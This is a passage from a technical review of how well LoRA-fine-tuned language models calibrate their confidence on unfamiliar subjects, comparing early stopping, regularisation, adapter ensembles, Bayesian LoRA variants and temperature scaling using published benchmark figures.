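| ARC-Easy | Qwen3-1.7B | 90.5% | 8.4 | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-0.6B | 60.1% | 36.3 | 91% |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-1.7B | 78.0% | 20.0 | 91% |

ECE roughly halved in all three cases, but the values in the last column hardly changed on the two ARC sets. There, the larger model's ECE was lower because it made fewer mistakes, and it may have been just as confident in the mistakes it did make. On OpenBookQA, the value in the last column fell by about 11 points.

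Xie and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B-Base follow the same pattern, though their training recipe was somewhat different. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an ECE of 8.1 on ARC-Challenge and 2.4 on ARC-Easy, which is low compared with the smaller models. But accuracy was 91.5% and 97.3%, and together these figures imply that average confidence in wrong answers was still at least about 95% on ARC-Challenge and 90% on ARC-Easy.

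A low ECE on an easy benchmark is little evidence that a model's confidence can be used to catch errors on a harder subject, where the model will make more of them.

### What happens on other subjects

Yang and colleagues give the most detailed results by subject, all for the Llama 2 7B model they fine-tuned on OpenBookQA in 2023. They label the point-estimate results MAP, a term for training with weight decay. However, their settings list a weight decay of zero, so the model was trained by plain maximum likelihood.

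| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Ceiling on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (in-domain) | 78.7% | 16.1 | 0.99 | 95% |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7% | 15.8 | 1.04 | 94% |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9% | 22.2 | 1.30 | 90% |
| MMLU health | 48.3% | 34.2 | 2.09 | 83% |
| MMLU computer science | 42.0% | 34.2 | 1.90 | 76% |
| MMLU engineering | 41.2% | 38.4 | 2.19 | 80% |
| MMLU law | 37.4% | 35.2 | 2.12 | 73% |

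ECE more than doubled on all four MMLU subjects. The NLL was well above 1.39, the score for giving every option 25%, so by that measure these probabilities were worse than treating all the options as equally likely.

The last column is a derivation, since the paper doesn't report average confidence. As with the Qwen3 figures earlier, it is the sum of accuracy and ECE, and it equals the actual average if the model was overconfident in every bin, which is likely but not certain. In that case, confidence fell by 19 points between OpenBookQA and computer science, while accuracy fell by 37. On the other three MMLU subjects, the fall in confidence was also between 40% and 54% of the fall in accuracy. (Without the assumption, the figures remain upper limits, and a lower upper limit doesn't prove that the average itself fell.)

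So the model's confidence did respond to the harder questions, but only about half as much as it should have.

A simple example shows how fine-tuning could produce this. Suppose a base model is perfectly calibrated. Its winning score leads the others by 2 on science questions and by 0.8 on law questions, so its confidence and accuracy are both 71% on science and 43% on law. Fine-tuning then triples all the scores without changing any answers. Confidence rises to 99% on science and 79% on law. The model is now overconfident by 28 points on science and 36 on law, because its confidence on science was already closer to 100% and had less room to rise. Its confidence is still lower on law than on science, but the drop is smaller than the drop in accuracy.

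These numbers resemble Yang and colleagues', but the example is incomplete. A model that was purely guessing would score all four options equally, so multiplying the differences between scores would leave its confidence at 25%. Qwen3-0.6B was close to guessing on physics, yet its average confidence was probably around 65%. On questions like these, the scores probably differ for reasons unrelated to the right answer, such as a familiar phrase or a preference for one letter, and larger differences raise confidence whatever their cause.

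Longer training can worsen overconfidence on the shifted split too. When Balabanov and Linander continued training on CommonsenseQA past the best point, their models became more confident in their answers to MMLU social science questions, including the wrong answers.

#### Is it the new subject or the harder questions?

The large ECEs on MMLU could come from the change of subject or from the lower accuracy, which leaves more room for overconfidence. ECE can be checked the same way as accuracy was earlier, by keeping the test questions the same and changing the training set. Yang et al. and Xie et al. report the figures, all for ordinary point-estimate fine-tuning.

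| Model | Test set | Training set | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | 84.7% | 13.4 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | 77.7% | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | 66.3% | 31.0 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | 67.9% | 22.2 |
| Llama3-8B (2026) | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | 81.3% | 17.2 |
| Llama3-8B (2026) | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | 79.8% | 18.3 |
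| Llama3-8B (2026) | SciQ | SciQ | 93.4% | 6.4 |
| Llama3-8B (2026) | SciQ | ARC-Easy | 92.4% | 6.7 |

Training on a different benchmark raised ECE by at most 2.4 points. In one case it lowered ECE by 9 points, probably because the model made only 4 passes through OpenBookQA, compared with 18 through the small ARC-Challenge set. For these benchmarks, question difficulty and training length affect ECE much more than whether the training and test sets match.

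They are all science benchmarks, though, and the result may not extend to law or health, for which neither paper has a matching model.

Confidence can also barely change when accuracy drops. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, and it scored 92.8% there but 72.1% on CommonsenseQA. Average confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE, which is 99.4% on ARC-Easy and 97.5% on CommonsenseQA. If the true averages are close to these limits, confidence fell by about 2 points while accuracy fell by 21.

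### How far to trust the subject scores

Small test sets inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated model would have no gap in any bin if the test set were infinitely large, but in a bin with ten answers, luck alone can make accuracy differ from confidence by 10 or 20 points. ECE counts the size of each gap and ignores its direction, so the gaps don't cancel. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected score is roughly

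$$\text{ECE}_0 \approx \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{c_k(1-c_k)}{n_k}}$$

where N is the number of questions, n is the number of answers in bin k and c is their average confidence. The last square root is the typical error of an accuracy measured on n answers, and the factor before it converts this into an average absolute error.

The engineering score is based on about 145 questions. With 15 bins between 0 and 100%, and confidences spread evenly between 25% and 100%, the formula gives an ECE of about 9 points even for a perfectly calibrated model. It would give 11 points if all 15 bins lay between 25% and 100%. For law, which has 1,763 questions, it gives less than 3 points.

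When a model is overconfident in every bin, chance makes some gaps larger and others smaller, and these errors largely cancel. Engineering's 38.4 points therefore don't include 9 points of noise, though they still carry the ordinary uncertainty of about 4 points in the accuracy. The inflation is a bigger problem when evaluating methods that correct overconfidence. Even a perfect method would score about 9 on engineering if its confidences were spread out in this way, so small differences between good methods mean little on this subject.

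The figure of 145 questions needs checking, because Yang and colleagues write that they used the public validation split of every benchmark as their test set. MMLU's validation split has only about 27 questions per subject, and engineering is a single subject. The six methods in the paper scored 38.7%, 38.9%, 39.1%, 39.6%, 41.2% and 41.9% on engineering. Three runs on 144 questions could produce all six scores, but several are impossible with three runs on 27. MMLU's test split has 145 engineering questions, and a program that processes them in groups of four and skips an incomplete last group would use 144. Yang and colleagues therefore almost certainly used the test split.

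The table of shifted results also has an error. Its OpenBookQA entry for an ensemble of three adapters has an accuracy of 68.0%, an ECE of 24.7 and an NLL of 2.46, which are the paper's values for the small Winogrande set. The correct values, from the in-domain results, are 79.3%, 13.3 and 0.87. The error makes the ensemble look worse than a single adapter on OpenBookQA, when it was slightly better. The point-estimate row is the same in both places, so the error doesn't affect the ceilings above.

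The lack of a comparison with the base model is a more serious limitation, and it also makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of Llama 2's overconfidence about law, if any, was there before it was fine-tuned on OpenBookQA.

### Limiting overconfidence during training

Confidence keeps growing as training goes on, so the obvious remedy is to stop early. Wang and colleagues tried stopping after one, two or three passes instead of twenty. This usually improved calibration, as did the other forms of restraint they tested. Stronger restraint often lowered accuracy, as on ARC-Easy, but early stopping raised it on MMLU STEM.

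It's harder to know when to stop training. Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training questions and kept the version of the model that was most accurate on them. Compared with training on all questions for 5,000 steps, this lowered ECE from 16.1 to 9.8 on OpenBookQA, but only from 31.2 to 30.8 on the small Winogrande set. On BoolQ, ECE rose from 4.0 to 7.4. Accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop because it stays nearly flat while confidence climbs, so the most accurate version can easily be an overconfident one from late in training. The loss on held-out questions is a better signal because it rises as the model makes more confident mistakes.

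Another approach is to keep the fine-tuned model's probabilities close to the base model's. Wang and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\beta \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here p is the fine-tuned model's probability for answer y, p₀ is the base model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree. With this term, making the scores ever larger eventually raises the total loss, because the penalty grows faster than the original loss shrinks. The approach depends on the base model being reasonably calibrated, because it also preserves the base model's mistakes.

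Wang and colleagues' third method was very strong weight decay on B, the adapter matrix that starts at zero. At every step, the training program updates B by

$$B \leftarrow B - \gamma\,(g + \lambda B)$$

where γ is the learning rate, g is the rescaled slope of the loss and λ is the strength of the decay. (The paper prints a minus sign before λB, which would make the weights grow.) The usual λ is 0.01. With the paper's learning rate of 0.00005, that shrinks B by about 0.05% over the whole of a 1,000-step training run, so it's no surprise that it made little difference. The authors used values of 100 to 1,000 instead. At 1,000, B shrinks by 5% at every step, and only a persistent push from the training questions can keep it away from zero.

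This strong decay prevented the huge rise in NLL on the MMLU subjects, which averaging over five adapters did not prevent on its own, but it also tended to reduce accuracy. Applying it only to A, the other adapter matrix, left the NLL high, and applying it to both matrices sharply reduced accuracy.

#### A method from 2026

All of these methods limit a model's confidence without distinguishing questions it is likely to get right from those it isn't. Xie and colleagues argue that ordinary training destroys the information needed to make this distinction. In one experiment, they divided images into those an early version of a classifier labelled with high confidence and those it was unsure about. By the end of training, the classifier's confidence was almost equally high for both groups.

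Their method, EUA-Cal, freezes an early version of the model and uses it as a reference for the rest of training. For language models, the reference is the base model or a version trained for 5 to 15 steps, depending on the model and benchmark. The loss has two extra terms. The first, with strength α, penalises differences from the early model's probabilities. The second, with strength β, penalises differences from another set of probabilities, calculated from how closely the early model's internal representation of a question resembles the average representation for each answer letter.

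The effect on a training question is easy to calculate. If the early probabilities for the correct letter are p′ and q′, the total loss is lowest when the model gives that letter a probability of

$$\frac{1 + \alpha p' + \beta q'}{1 + \alpha + \beta}$$

The paper recommends values between 0.1 and 0.3 for both strengths. With both at 0.3, the target for a question is 78% if both early estimates are 40%, and 98% if both are 95%. Label smoothing, an older method, also lowers the target from 100%, but to the same number for every question, which is 96% for four options at the setting used in this paper.

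The next table shows results for Llama3-8B after training on ARC-Easy. Focal loss, another older method, gives less weight to questions the model already answers correctly with high confidence. IB-EDL trains the model to output an amount of evidence for each option and penalises excessive evidence.

| Method | ECE on ARC-Easy (in-domain) | ECE on SciQ | ECE on ARC-Challenge | ECE on CommonsenseQA | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge |
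|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.5 | 6.7 | 18.3 | 25.4 | 79.8% |
| Label smoothing | 3.8 | 5.0 | 18.7 | 21.8 | 76.2% |
| Focal loss | 4.3 | 5.5 | 16.3 | 19.5 | 77.0% |
| IB-EDL | 2.5 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 16.1 | 79.8% |
| EUA-Cal | 1.7 | 2.5 | 9.3 | 12.5 | 77.6% |

EUA-Cal has the lowest ECE in every column but, unlike IB-EDL, it loses about 2 points of accuracy on ARC-Challenge. The choice between them also depends on how calibration is measured. When models were trained and tested on ARC-Challenge, the two methods had almost the same ECE, at 3.6 for EUA-Cal and 4.0 for IB-EDL. With bins that each hold the same number of answers, the figures were 4.2 for EUA-Cal and 10.0 for IB-EDL.

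Reducing a model's confidence can make it underconfident when it makes few mistakes. Label smoothing raised Qwen3-8B-Base's ECE from 2.4 to 3.9 on ARC-Easy, where the model got only 2.6% of the questions wrong. Overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above the error rate, so the model must have been underconfident on some answers.

Calibration remains harder on the shifted splits. EUA-Cal halved the ECE on CommonsenseQA to 12.5, but that is still about seven times its in-domain ECE. The method chooses its early reference model using validation questions from the training benchmark, and nothing in it indicates how confident the model should be on a different kind of question.

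## Averaging over several sets of adapter weights

Fine-tuning on a few thousand questions leaves an adapter's weights very uncertain. Fine-tuning the same model twice, with different random starting values or the questions in a different order, produces two adapters that fit the training questions about equally well but disagree on some new ones. Point-estimate fine-tuning keeps only one adapter. Averaging the predictions of many plausible adapters instead makes the model confident only where most of them agree.

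In Bayesian terms, each possible set of weights W has a posterior probability given the training data D. It is proportional to W's prior probability times the probability that W gives to the training answers. The ideal prediction for a question x weights every W by its posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\,p(W \mid D)\,dW \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, W_n)$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly over millions of adapter weights, so methods approximate it with the sum on the right. They obtain N sets of weights, compute the answer probabilities with each set, and average those probabilities. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the N sets.

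Suppose three adapters each give 94% to their preferred answer and 2% to each of the others:

| Question | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, 94% | A, 94% | A, 94% | A 94%, others 2% each |
| Second | A, 94% | A, 94% | C, 94% | A 63%, C 33%, others 2% each |

Every adapter is 94% sure on the second question, but the average is only 63% sure. If C is correct, the three adapters have a mean negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 2.63, while the averaged prediction has an NLL of 1.12. Two inequalities hold for any set of adapters:

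$$\max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_n p_n(y) \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \max_y p_n(y), \qquad -\log \frac{1}{N}\sum_n p_n(y) \le -\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log p_n(y)$$

The averaged prediction is therefore never more confident than its members are on average, and its NLL is never worse than their mean. Both hold even for badly chosen adapters, so a better NLL than a typical member's is not evidence that the adapters represent the posterior well. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that all the adapters make, as all three do on the first question if A is wrong.

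### Several adapters, or several versions of one

The simplest method is to train several adapters separately. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained five for LLaMA-13b, each from different random starting values and with the questions in a different order. At prediction time, the program loads the large model once, which takes 6 seconds, and then swaps the adapters in and out, which takes 0.1 seconds each. The method still requires five training runs, and each question requires five passes through the model.

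On CommonsenseQA, varying the order of the training questions contributed more to the ensemble's benefit than varying the random starting values. Adding more adapters, up to 20, kept helping but by less and less. Strong regularisation, such as early stopping or penalising departures from the base model, could remove the benefit because the adapters stayed too similar. Wang and colleagues found that the ensembles improved NLL and expected calibration error (ECE) on unfamiliar subjects, but averaging did not restore the ability to answer MMLU questions that the models had lost by training on CommonsenseQA.

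Monte Carlo dropout needs only one adapter. Dropout sets a random selection of a layer's inputs, often 10%, to zero at each training step, and programs normally switch it off after training. Leaving it on and running the same question several times gives slightly different predictions. In the usual LoRA setup, dropout affects only the adapter's inputs and all the passes share the same weights, so the predictions may not differ much. Wang and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout improved only marginally on a single model, far less than an ensemble using the same number of passes did.

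A checkpoint ensemble also comes from one training run. It averages the predictions of versions of the adapter saved at different steps.

### Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues start from a finished adapter with weights θ̂ and estimate how far the weights could move before the model fitted the training questions noticeably worse. The curvature of the loss measures this. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the training questions have fixed that weight closely. The method approximates the posterior by a Gaussian distribution:

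$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here F is an estimate of the curvature and λ is the precision of the prior, so a larger λ means less noise. If λ is 1, a weight with a curvature of 99 has a variance of 0.01, while a weight that the training questions don't constrain at all has a variance of 1.

For six million weights, F would have 36 trillion entries, so Yang and colleagues treat each adapter matrix separately. They write its part of F as a product of two smaller matrices and compress the larger one.

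The next step replaces the model's scores f with a straight-line approximation around the finished adapter:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

J holds the slopes of the answer scores with respect to the weights. The weights have a Gaussian distribution, so the scores do too, with covariance JΣJᵀ. The program draws scores from this distribution, applies softmax to each draw and averages the probabilities.

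With two options, the result is easy to approximate. If the winning score leads by m and the variance of that lead is v, the averaged confidence is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\right)}$$

A lead of 4 normally means 98% confidence, but with a variance of 16 it means only 81%. Yang and colleagues found that a version of this shortcut for more options worked less well than drawing samples. The shortcut still makes it clear that Laplace-LoRA in effect shrinks the scores by an amount that depends on the question.

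The value of λ sets the overall amount of noise. Yang and colleagues chose it in two ways. One maximises an estimate of how probable the training answers are under the whole range of weights, and needs no extra data. The other minimises the NLL on separate validation questions.

### Learning the noise during training

BLoB, which Yibin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the adapter matrix A. At each training step it draws new random noise ε and uses the weights

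$$W = W_0 + B(M + S \circ \varepsilon)$$

where W₀ is the frozen matrix, M holds the means, S holds the standard deviations, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. B has no noise. The loss is the usual one plus a penalty for departing from the prior. With a standard normal prior, a number with mean μ and standard deviation σ adds a penalty proportional to

$$\frac{\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1}{2} - \log \sigma$$

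When noise makes the answers worse, reducing it lowers the usual loss, but the penalty grows without limit as σ approaches zero. Training balances the two, and the final prediction is an average over ten draws of the noise.

The standard deviations add a second copy of A to every adapter. To avoid this, Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, put the noise on a short list of r numbers between B and A, where r is the rank of the adapter:

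$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s_\mu + s_\sigma \circ \varepsilon)\,A$$

ScalaBL can randomly strengthen or weaken the adapter's r patterns of change, but cannot vary the patterns themselves. For Qwen2.5-7B with rank 8, it adds 912 numbers to ordinary LoRA, while BLoB adds about 1.6 million. This difference saves little memory, because the frozen model takes up most of it. Training on the small Winogrande set used 22.8 gigabytes with ScalaBL and 23.5 with BLoB.

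*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both A and B random. A small random matrix, 9 by 9 in the main tests, controls each through learned projections. A learned transformation lets the small matrix follow a more flexible distribution than a Gaussian. The method adds 0.42 million trainable parameters to LoRA's 4.48 million.

### Adding noise to a finished adapter

Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB), from Shi and colleagues, looks for the largest amount of noise that a finished adapter can tolerate. It first rewrites the adapter without changing the product BA:

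$$B = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top, \qquad B' = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d), \qquad A' = V^\top A$$

The columns of U are perpendicular and equal in length, and dᵢ is the strength of B in the direction of column i. TFB adds noise with standard deviation σ/dᵢ to row i of A′. Multiplying by B′ cancels dᵢ, so the noise has the same strength σ in each of these directions.

A single σ applies to the whole model. The program tries a value, measures the NLL on 500 training questions, and raises or lowers σ until it finds roughly the largest value that changes the NLL by no more than 0.3%. If the NLL was 0.2000 without noise, for example, it is allowed to rise to 0.2006. Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this search is equivalent to minimising a loss with a penalty like BLoB's. But the user still has to choose the tolerance, and Shi and colleagues note that it can usually be larger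 for an overfitted adapter.

### What averaging costs

Lin and colleagues measured several methods on the medium Winogrande set. The table gives times as multiples of ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and prediction.

| Method | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three adapters | 3 | 3 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| BLoB, four samples | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four samples | 1.2 | 2.8 |

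Most of the methods take little compute to train but are slow to use. Laplace-LoRA has to compute the slopes J for every new question, which takes time and memory. In the ScalaBL experiments with Qwen2.5-32B, it needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on a large graphics processor, even when processing one question at a time.

On OpenBookQA, TFB's search took about half as long as fine-tuning. On the small Winogrande set, it took more than three times as long as fine-tuning with the same batch size, because the search always uses 500 questions, however short the training was. Larger batches made the search much faster.

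### Llama 2 on computing, engineering, law and health

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared several of these methods on Llama 2 7B after 5,000 training steps on OpenBookQA. The table shows ECE. For the first four methods, the standard deviation across runs ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 points on computer science and engineering, and was less than 1 point on law and health.

| Method | OpenBookQA (in-domain) | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
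|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 16.1 | 34.2 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 15.0 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| Three checkpoints | 12.4 | 29.1 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Three adapters | 13.3 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 32.7 | 31.0 |
| Laplace-LoRA, last layer only | 15.8 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| Laplace-LoRA, all adapters | 6.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 17.9 |

Laplace-LoRA cut ECE by more than half on computer science and by about 30% on law. Accuracy hardly changed on law (37.4% before and 37.3% after) but rose from 42.0% to 45.1% on computer science, probably by luck. The paper reports a spread of 0.0 for both Laplace versions on every shifted subject, which suggests that their results come from a single run. The last-layer version scored 45.6% on computer science, so the underlying adapter was probably better than average at that subject.

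The probabilities were still poor. Giving every option 25% would have produced an NLL of 1.39. The actual NLL was only slightly better than that on computer science (1.35), and it was worse on health (1.50), engineering (1.58) and law (1.74).

Another test of the method is whether confidence falls further when the subject changes. As before, accuracy plus ECE gives the average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin. The table shows the fall, in percentage points, from OpenBookQA to each subject. For Laplace-LoRA, the fall in confidence is an upper limit because the model may be underconfident on some OpenBookQA answers.

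| Subject | Accuracy, single adapter | Confidence, single adapter | Accuracy, Laplace-LoRA | Confidence, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 37 | 19 | 34 | 24 |
| Engineering | 38 | 15 | 40 | 21 |
| Law | 41 | 22 | 42 | 23 |
| Health | 30 | 12 | 30 | 18 |

Laplace-LoRA lowered average confidence by 10 to 16 points on the four MMLU subjects, but also by about 10 points on OpenBookQA. Most of its benefit came from lower confidence everywhere. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one fixed number, could produce a similar pattern, because when confidence is close to 100%, even a large change in score changes the percentage only slightly. A comparison with temperature scaling, like the one in Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, is therefore important.

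The size of the improvement also depends on how badly the single adapter was overfitted. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with an adapter from the step that was most accurate on validation questions, and used those questions to choose λ as well:

| Method | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 22.0 | 20.7 | 28.4 | 23.2 |
| Three checkpoints | 17.4 | 15.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
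| Laplace-LoRA, last layer only | 12.6 | 12.6 | 15.7 | 15.3 |
| Laplace-LoRA, all adapters | 14.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 |

Choosing a better step for a single adapter achieved about two thirds of Laplace-LoRA's original improvement on computer science, law and health, and exceeded it on engineering. The last-layer version, which had barely helped before, now had the lowest ECE on every subject. On law, its ECE fell from 33.6 to 15.7, while the single adapter's fell only from 35.2 to 28.4. The new way of choosing λ therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement, and the amount of noise added seems to matter more than which weights receive it.

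### Chemistry and physics

The ScalaBL paper has the most repeated runs. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on OpenBookQA eight times with each method and tested it on about 100 college chemistry questions and 100 college physics questions.

| Method | ECE, OpenBookQA | ECE, chemistry | ECE, physics | Accuracy, chemistry | Accuracy, physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 6.4 | 23.3 ± 2.2 | 23.2 ± 3.2 | 53.0% | 53.0% |
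| Dropout | 6.6 | 23.7 ± 1.6 | 21.6 ± 2.1 | 52.8% | 51.0% |
| Three adapters | 5.0 | 19.5 ± 1.4 | 17.3 ± 2.0 | 53.3% | 53.9% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 1.9 | 14.3 ± 2.1 | 11.9 ± 4.5 | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| BLoB | 2.2 | 16.2 ± 2.2 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| ScalaBL | 2.4 | 16.9 ± 1.8 | 16.3 ± 1.8 | 52.6% | 53.1% |

Every method was much worse calibrated on chemistry and physics than in-domain. The three Bayesian methods at the bottom had ECEs close to 2 on OpenBookQA and between 12 and 17 on the new subjects, but they still did better than a single adapter. Accuracy barely changed, except that Laplace-LoRA lost about 4 points on chemistry.

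With only 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 11 if its confidences were spread evenly between 25% and 100%. Laplace-LoRA's physics result is close to that level, so ranking the three Bayesian methods on these subjects makes little sense. The spreads also understate the uncertainty because they only measure variation between training runs. Every run answered the same 100 questions, and a different set could easily shift accuracy by 5 points.

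The same paper also reports results for Llama 2 7B, with three runs per method. The ensemble of three adapters had an ECE of 20.9 on physics, against 22.7 for BLoB and 22.0 for ScalaBL. On chemistry, all three methods were close to 16. Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE on both subjects, but Samplawski and colleagues took those figures from the BLoB paper, which used a more heavily compressed base model.

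Larger models may gain less from averaging. When Qwen2.5-32B was trained and tested on OpenBookQA, a single adapter had an ECE of 2.2, compared with 2.5 for BLoB and 2.3 for ScalaBL. The paper has no results under distribution shift for a model of this size.

Shi and colleagues applied TFB to three kinds of adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, again after training on OpenBookQA:

| Starting adapter | ECE on chemistry before TFB | ECE on chemistry after TFB |
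|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.5 ± 2.6 | 14.6 ± 1.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with weight decay | 34.8 ± 3.8 | 27.2 ± 2.6 |
| BLoB's means, without its noise | 26.7 ± 3.1 | 18.5 ± 6.8 |

The first two adapters come from nearly the same training recipe and start with similar ECEs, but TFB helped one of them more than twice as much as the other. The paper's discussion of the shifted results doesn't explain this. On physics, TFB lowered the ECE of BLoB's means from 25.4 to 20.5, with a spread of more than 5 points before and after. Even on chemistry, where the starting adapters had NLLs between 1.53 and 1.97, the best NLL after TFB was 1.36, barely better than giving each option a 25% probability.

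### Bayesian-LoRA and its borrowed baselines

Lin and colleagues report the strongest results on the four broader MMLU subjects. They trained Llama 2 7B on OpenBookQA in three runs, and Bayesian-LoRA had an ECE of 11.1 on computer science, 20.4 on engineering, 16.5 on law and 12.9 on health. They list it as the best method on every subject except engineering, where Laplace-LoRA was ahead.

However, the baseline figures appear to come from two different sets of models. Many of them match Yang and colleagues' figures to the last digit. The single adapter's OpenBookQA figures match the validation-selected model, but its figures for the shifted subjects match the more overfitted model from step 5,000. Its ECE therefore seems to jump from 9.8 in-domain to 38.4 on engineering. For Laplace-LoRA on the shifted subjects, accuracy matches one model and ECE matches the other.

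Using Yang and colleagues' validation-selected results throughout changes the comparison. On engineering, Bayesian-LoRA's ECE of 20.4 is no real improvement on the single adapter's 20.7, and its accuracy is lower (37.5% against 44.4%). Last-layer Laplace-LoRA now beats Bayesian-LoRA on law as well as engineering, while Bayesian-LoRA stays ahead on computer science and health. Bayesian-LoRA still has the lowest NLL on all four subjects, though by only 0.01 on engineering.

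The training recipes also differ. Lin and colleagues used label smoothing, which can reduce overconfidence on its own, and they attached adapters to the query and key matrices, whereas Yang and colleagues used query and value. One of Lin and colleagues' tests suggests that the noise does help, at least in-domain. On OpenBookQA, their method had an ECE of 9.8 with almost no noise and 5.7 in its full version. If both versions used label smoothing, the smoothing can't explain this difference.

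### Why the noise may be wrong for another subject

None of these methods uses questions from the new subject to decide how much noise to add. TFB sets σ with training questions, Laplace-LoRA sets λ with training or validation questions from the same benchmark, and BLoB, ScalaBL and Bayesian-LoRA learn their noise from the training loss. The same noise in the weights is supposed to change the scores more on unfamiliar questions.

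The sets of adapter weights may not differ enough in their scores for averaging to correct the model's overconfidence. In the two-option approximation above, suppose the winning score leads by 4 on science questions and by 3 on law questions, and the noise in the lead has a standard deviation of 2 on both. Averaging lowers confidence from 98% to 92% on science and from 95% to 87% on law. If the model gets only 60% of the law questions right, the noise on law would need a standard deviation of about 12 to bring confidence down to that level. The actual noise depends on how sensitive the law scores are to the adapter weights, and a model can get law questions wrong even when its scores are not sensitive to those weights.

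All these methods vary the adapter and leave the base model's weights fixed. If the base model has learned a false legal rule and fine-tuning on science questions doesn't correct it, the model will probably give the same wrong answer with similar confidence under every sampled adapter. Averaging accounts for uncertainty about what the model learned from the fine-tuning questions, which may be a small part of the model's uncertainty about law.

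Overfitting also causes a problem for Laplace-LoRA. With two options, a training question's contribution to the curvature F is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's confidence. This factor is 0.21 at 70% confidence and 0.001 at 99.9%. Once the model is nearly certain of its training answers, F carries little information about which weights those answers depend on, and the amount of noise depends mostly on λ.

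The noise can also be far too large. When Samplawski and colleagues trained and tested Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Easy, Laplace-LoRA raised ECE from 4.2 to 33.8. The model got 95% of the questions right, so most of that error must have come from underconfidence. On OpenBookQA, the same method and base model gave an ECE of 1.9.

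## Rescaling confidence after training

The simplest correction for overconfidence leaves the adapter alone and changes only the last step of the calculation. Temperature scaling divides all the answer scores by one number T before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_T(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Dividing every score by the same positive number, T, keeps the scores in the same order, so the model picks the same answers and its accuracy doesn't change. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes the model more confident. The experimenter chooses T by trying different values on validation questions and keeping the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL).

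### One temperature for two subjects

Suppose a model fine-tuned on science answers 70% of the validation questions correctly, and its highest score on every question is 6 more than each of the other three (the numbers are invented).

| T | Lead after division | Confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 99% | 1.81 |
| 2 | 3 | 87% | 1.04 |
| 3.08 | 1.95 | 70% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 53% | 1.00 |

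The best temperature for the science questions is 3.08, which makes confidence equal to accuracy. If the winning score on law questions leads by 4 and the model gets 40% right, this temperature lowers its confidence on law from 95% to 55%. That removes most of the overconfidence, but confidence is still 15 points above accuracy. Matching the two on law would take a temperature of 5.77, which would lower confidence on science to 49%, far below the model's accuracy there.

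One temperature can correct the model's confidence on both subjects if fine-tuning has multiplied all the scores by about the same factor. In the earlier example, fine-tuning tripled the scores of a perfectly calibrated base model, so a temperature of 3 would restore the right confidence on both science and law.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured how much the choice of validation questions matters. For each of four chat models already trained on human preferences between responses, they fitted one temperature on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses, and another on a benchmark that mixes MMLU, medical exam questions, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. They then measured each model's expected calibration error (ECE) on the mixed benchmark at both temperatures.

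| Model | T from Alpaca | T from the benchmark | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, Alpaca's T | ECE, benchmark's T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
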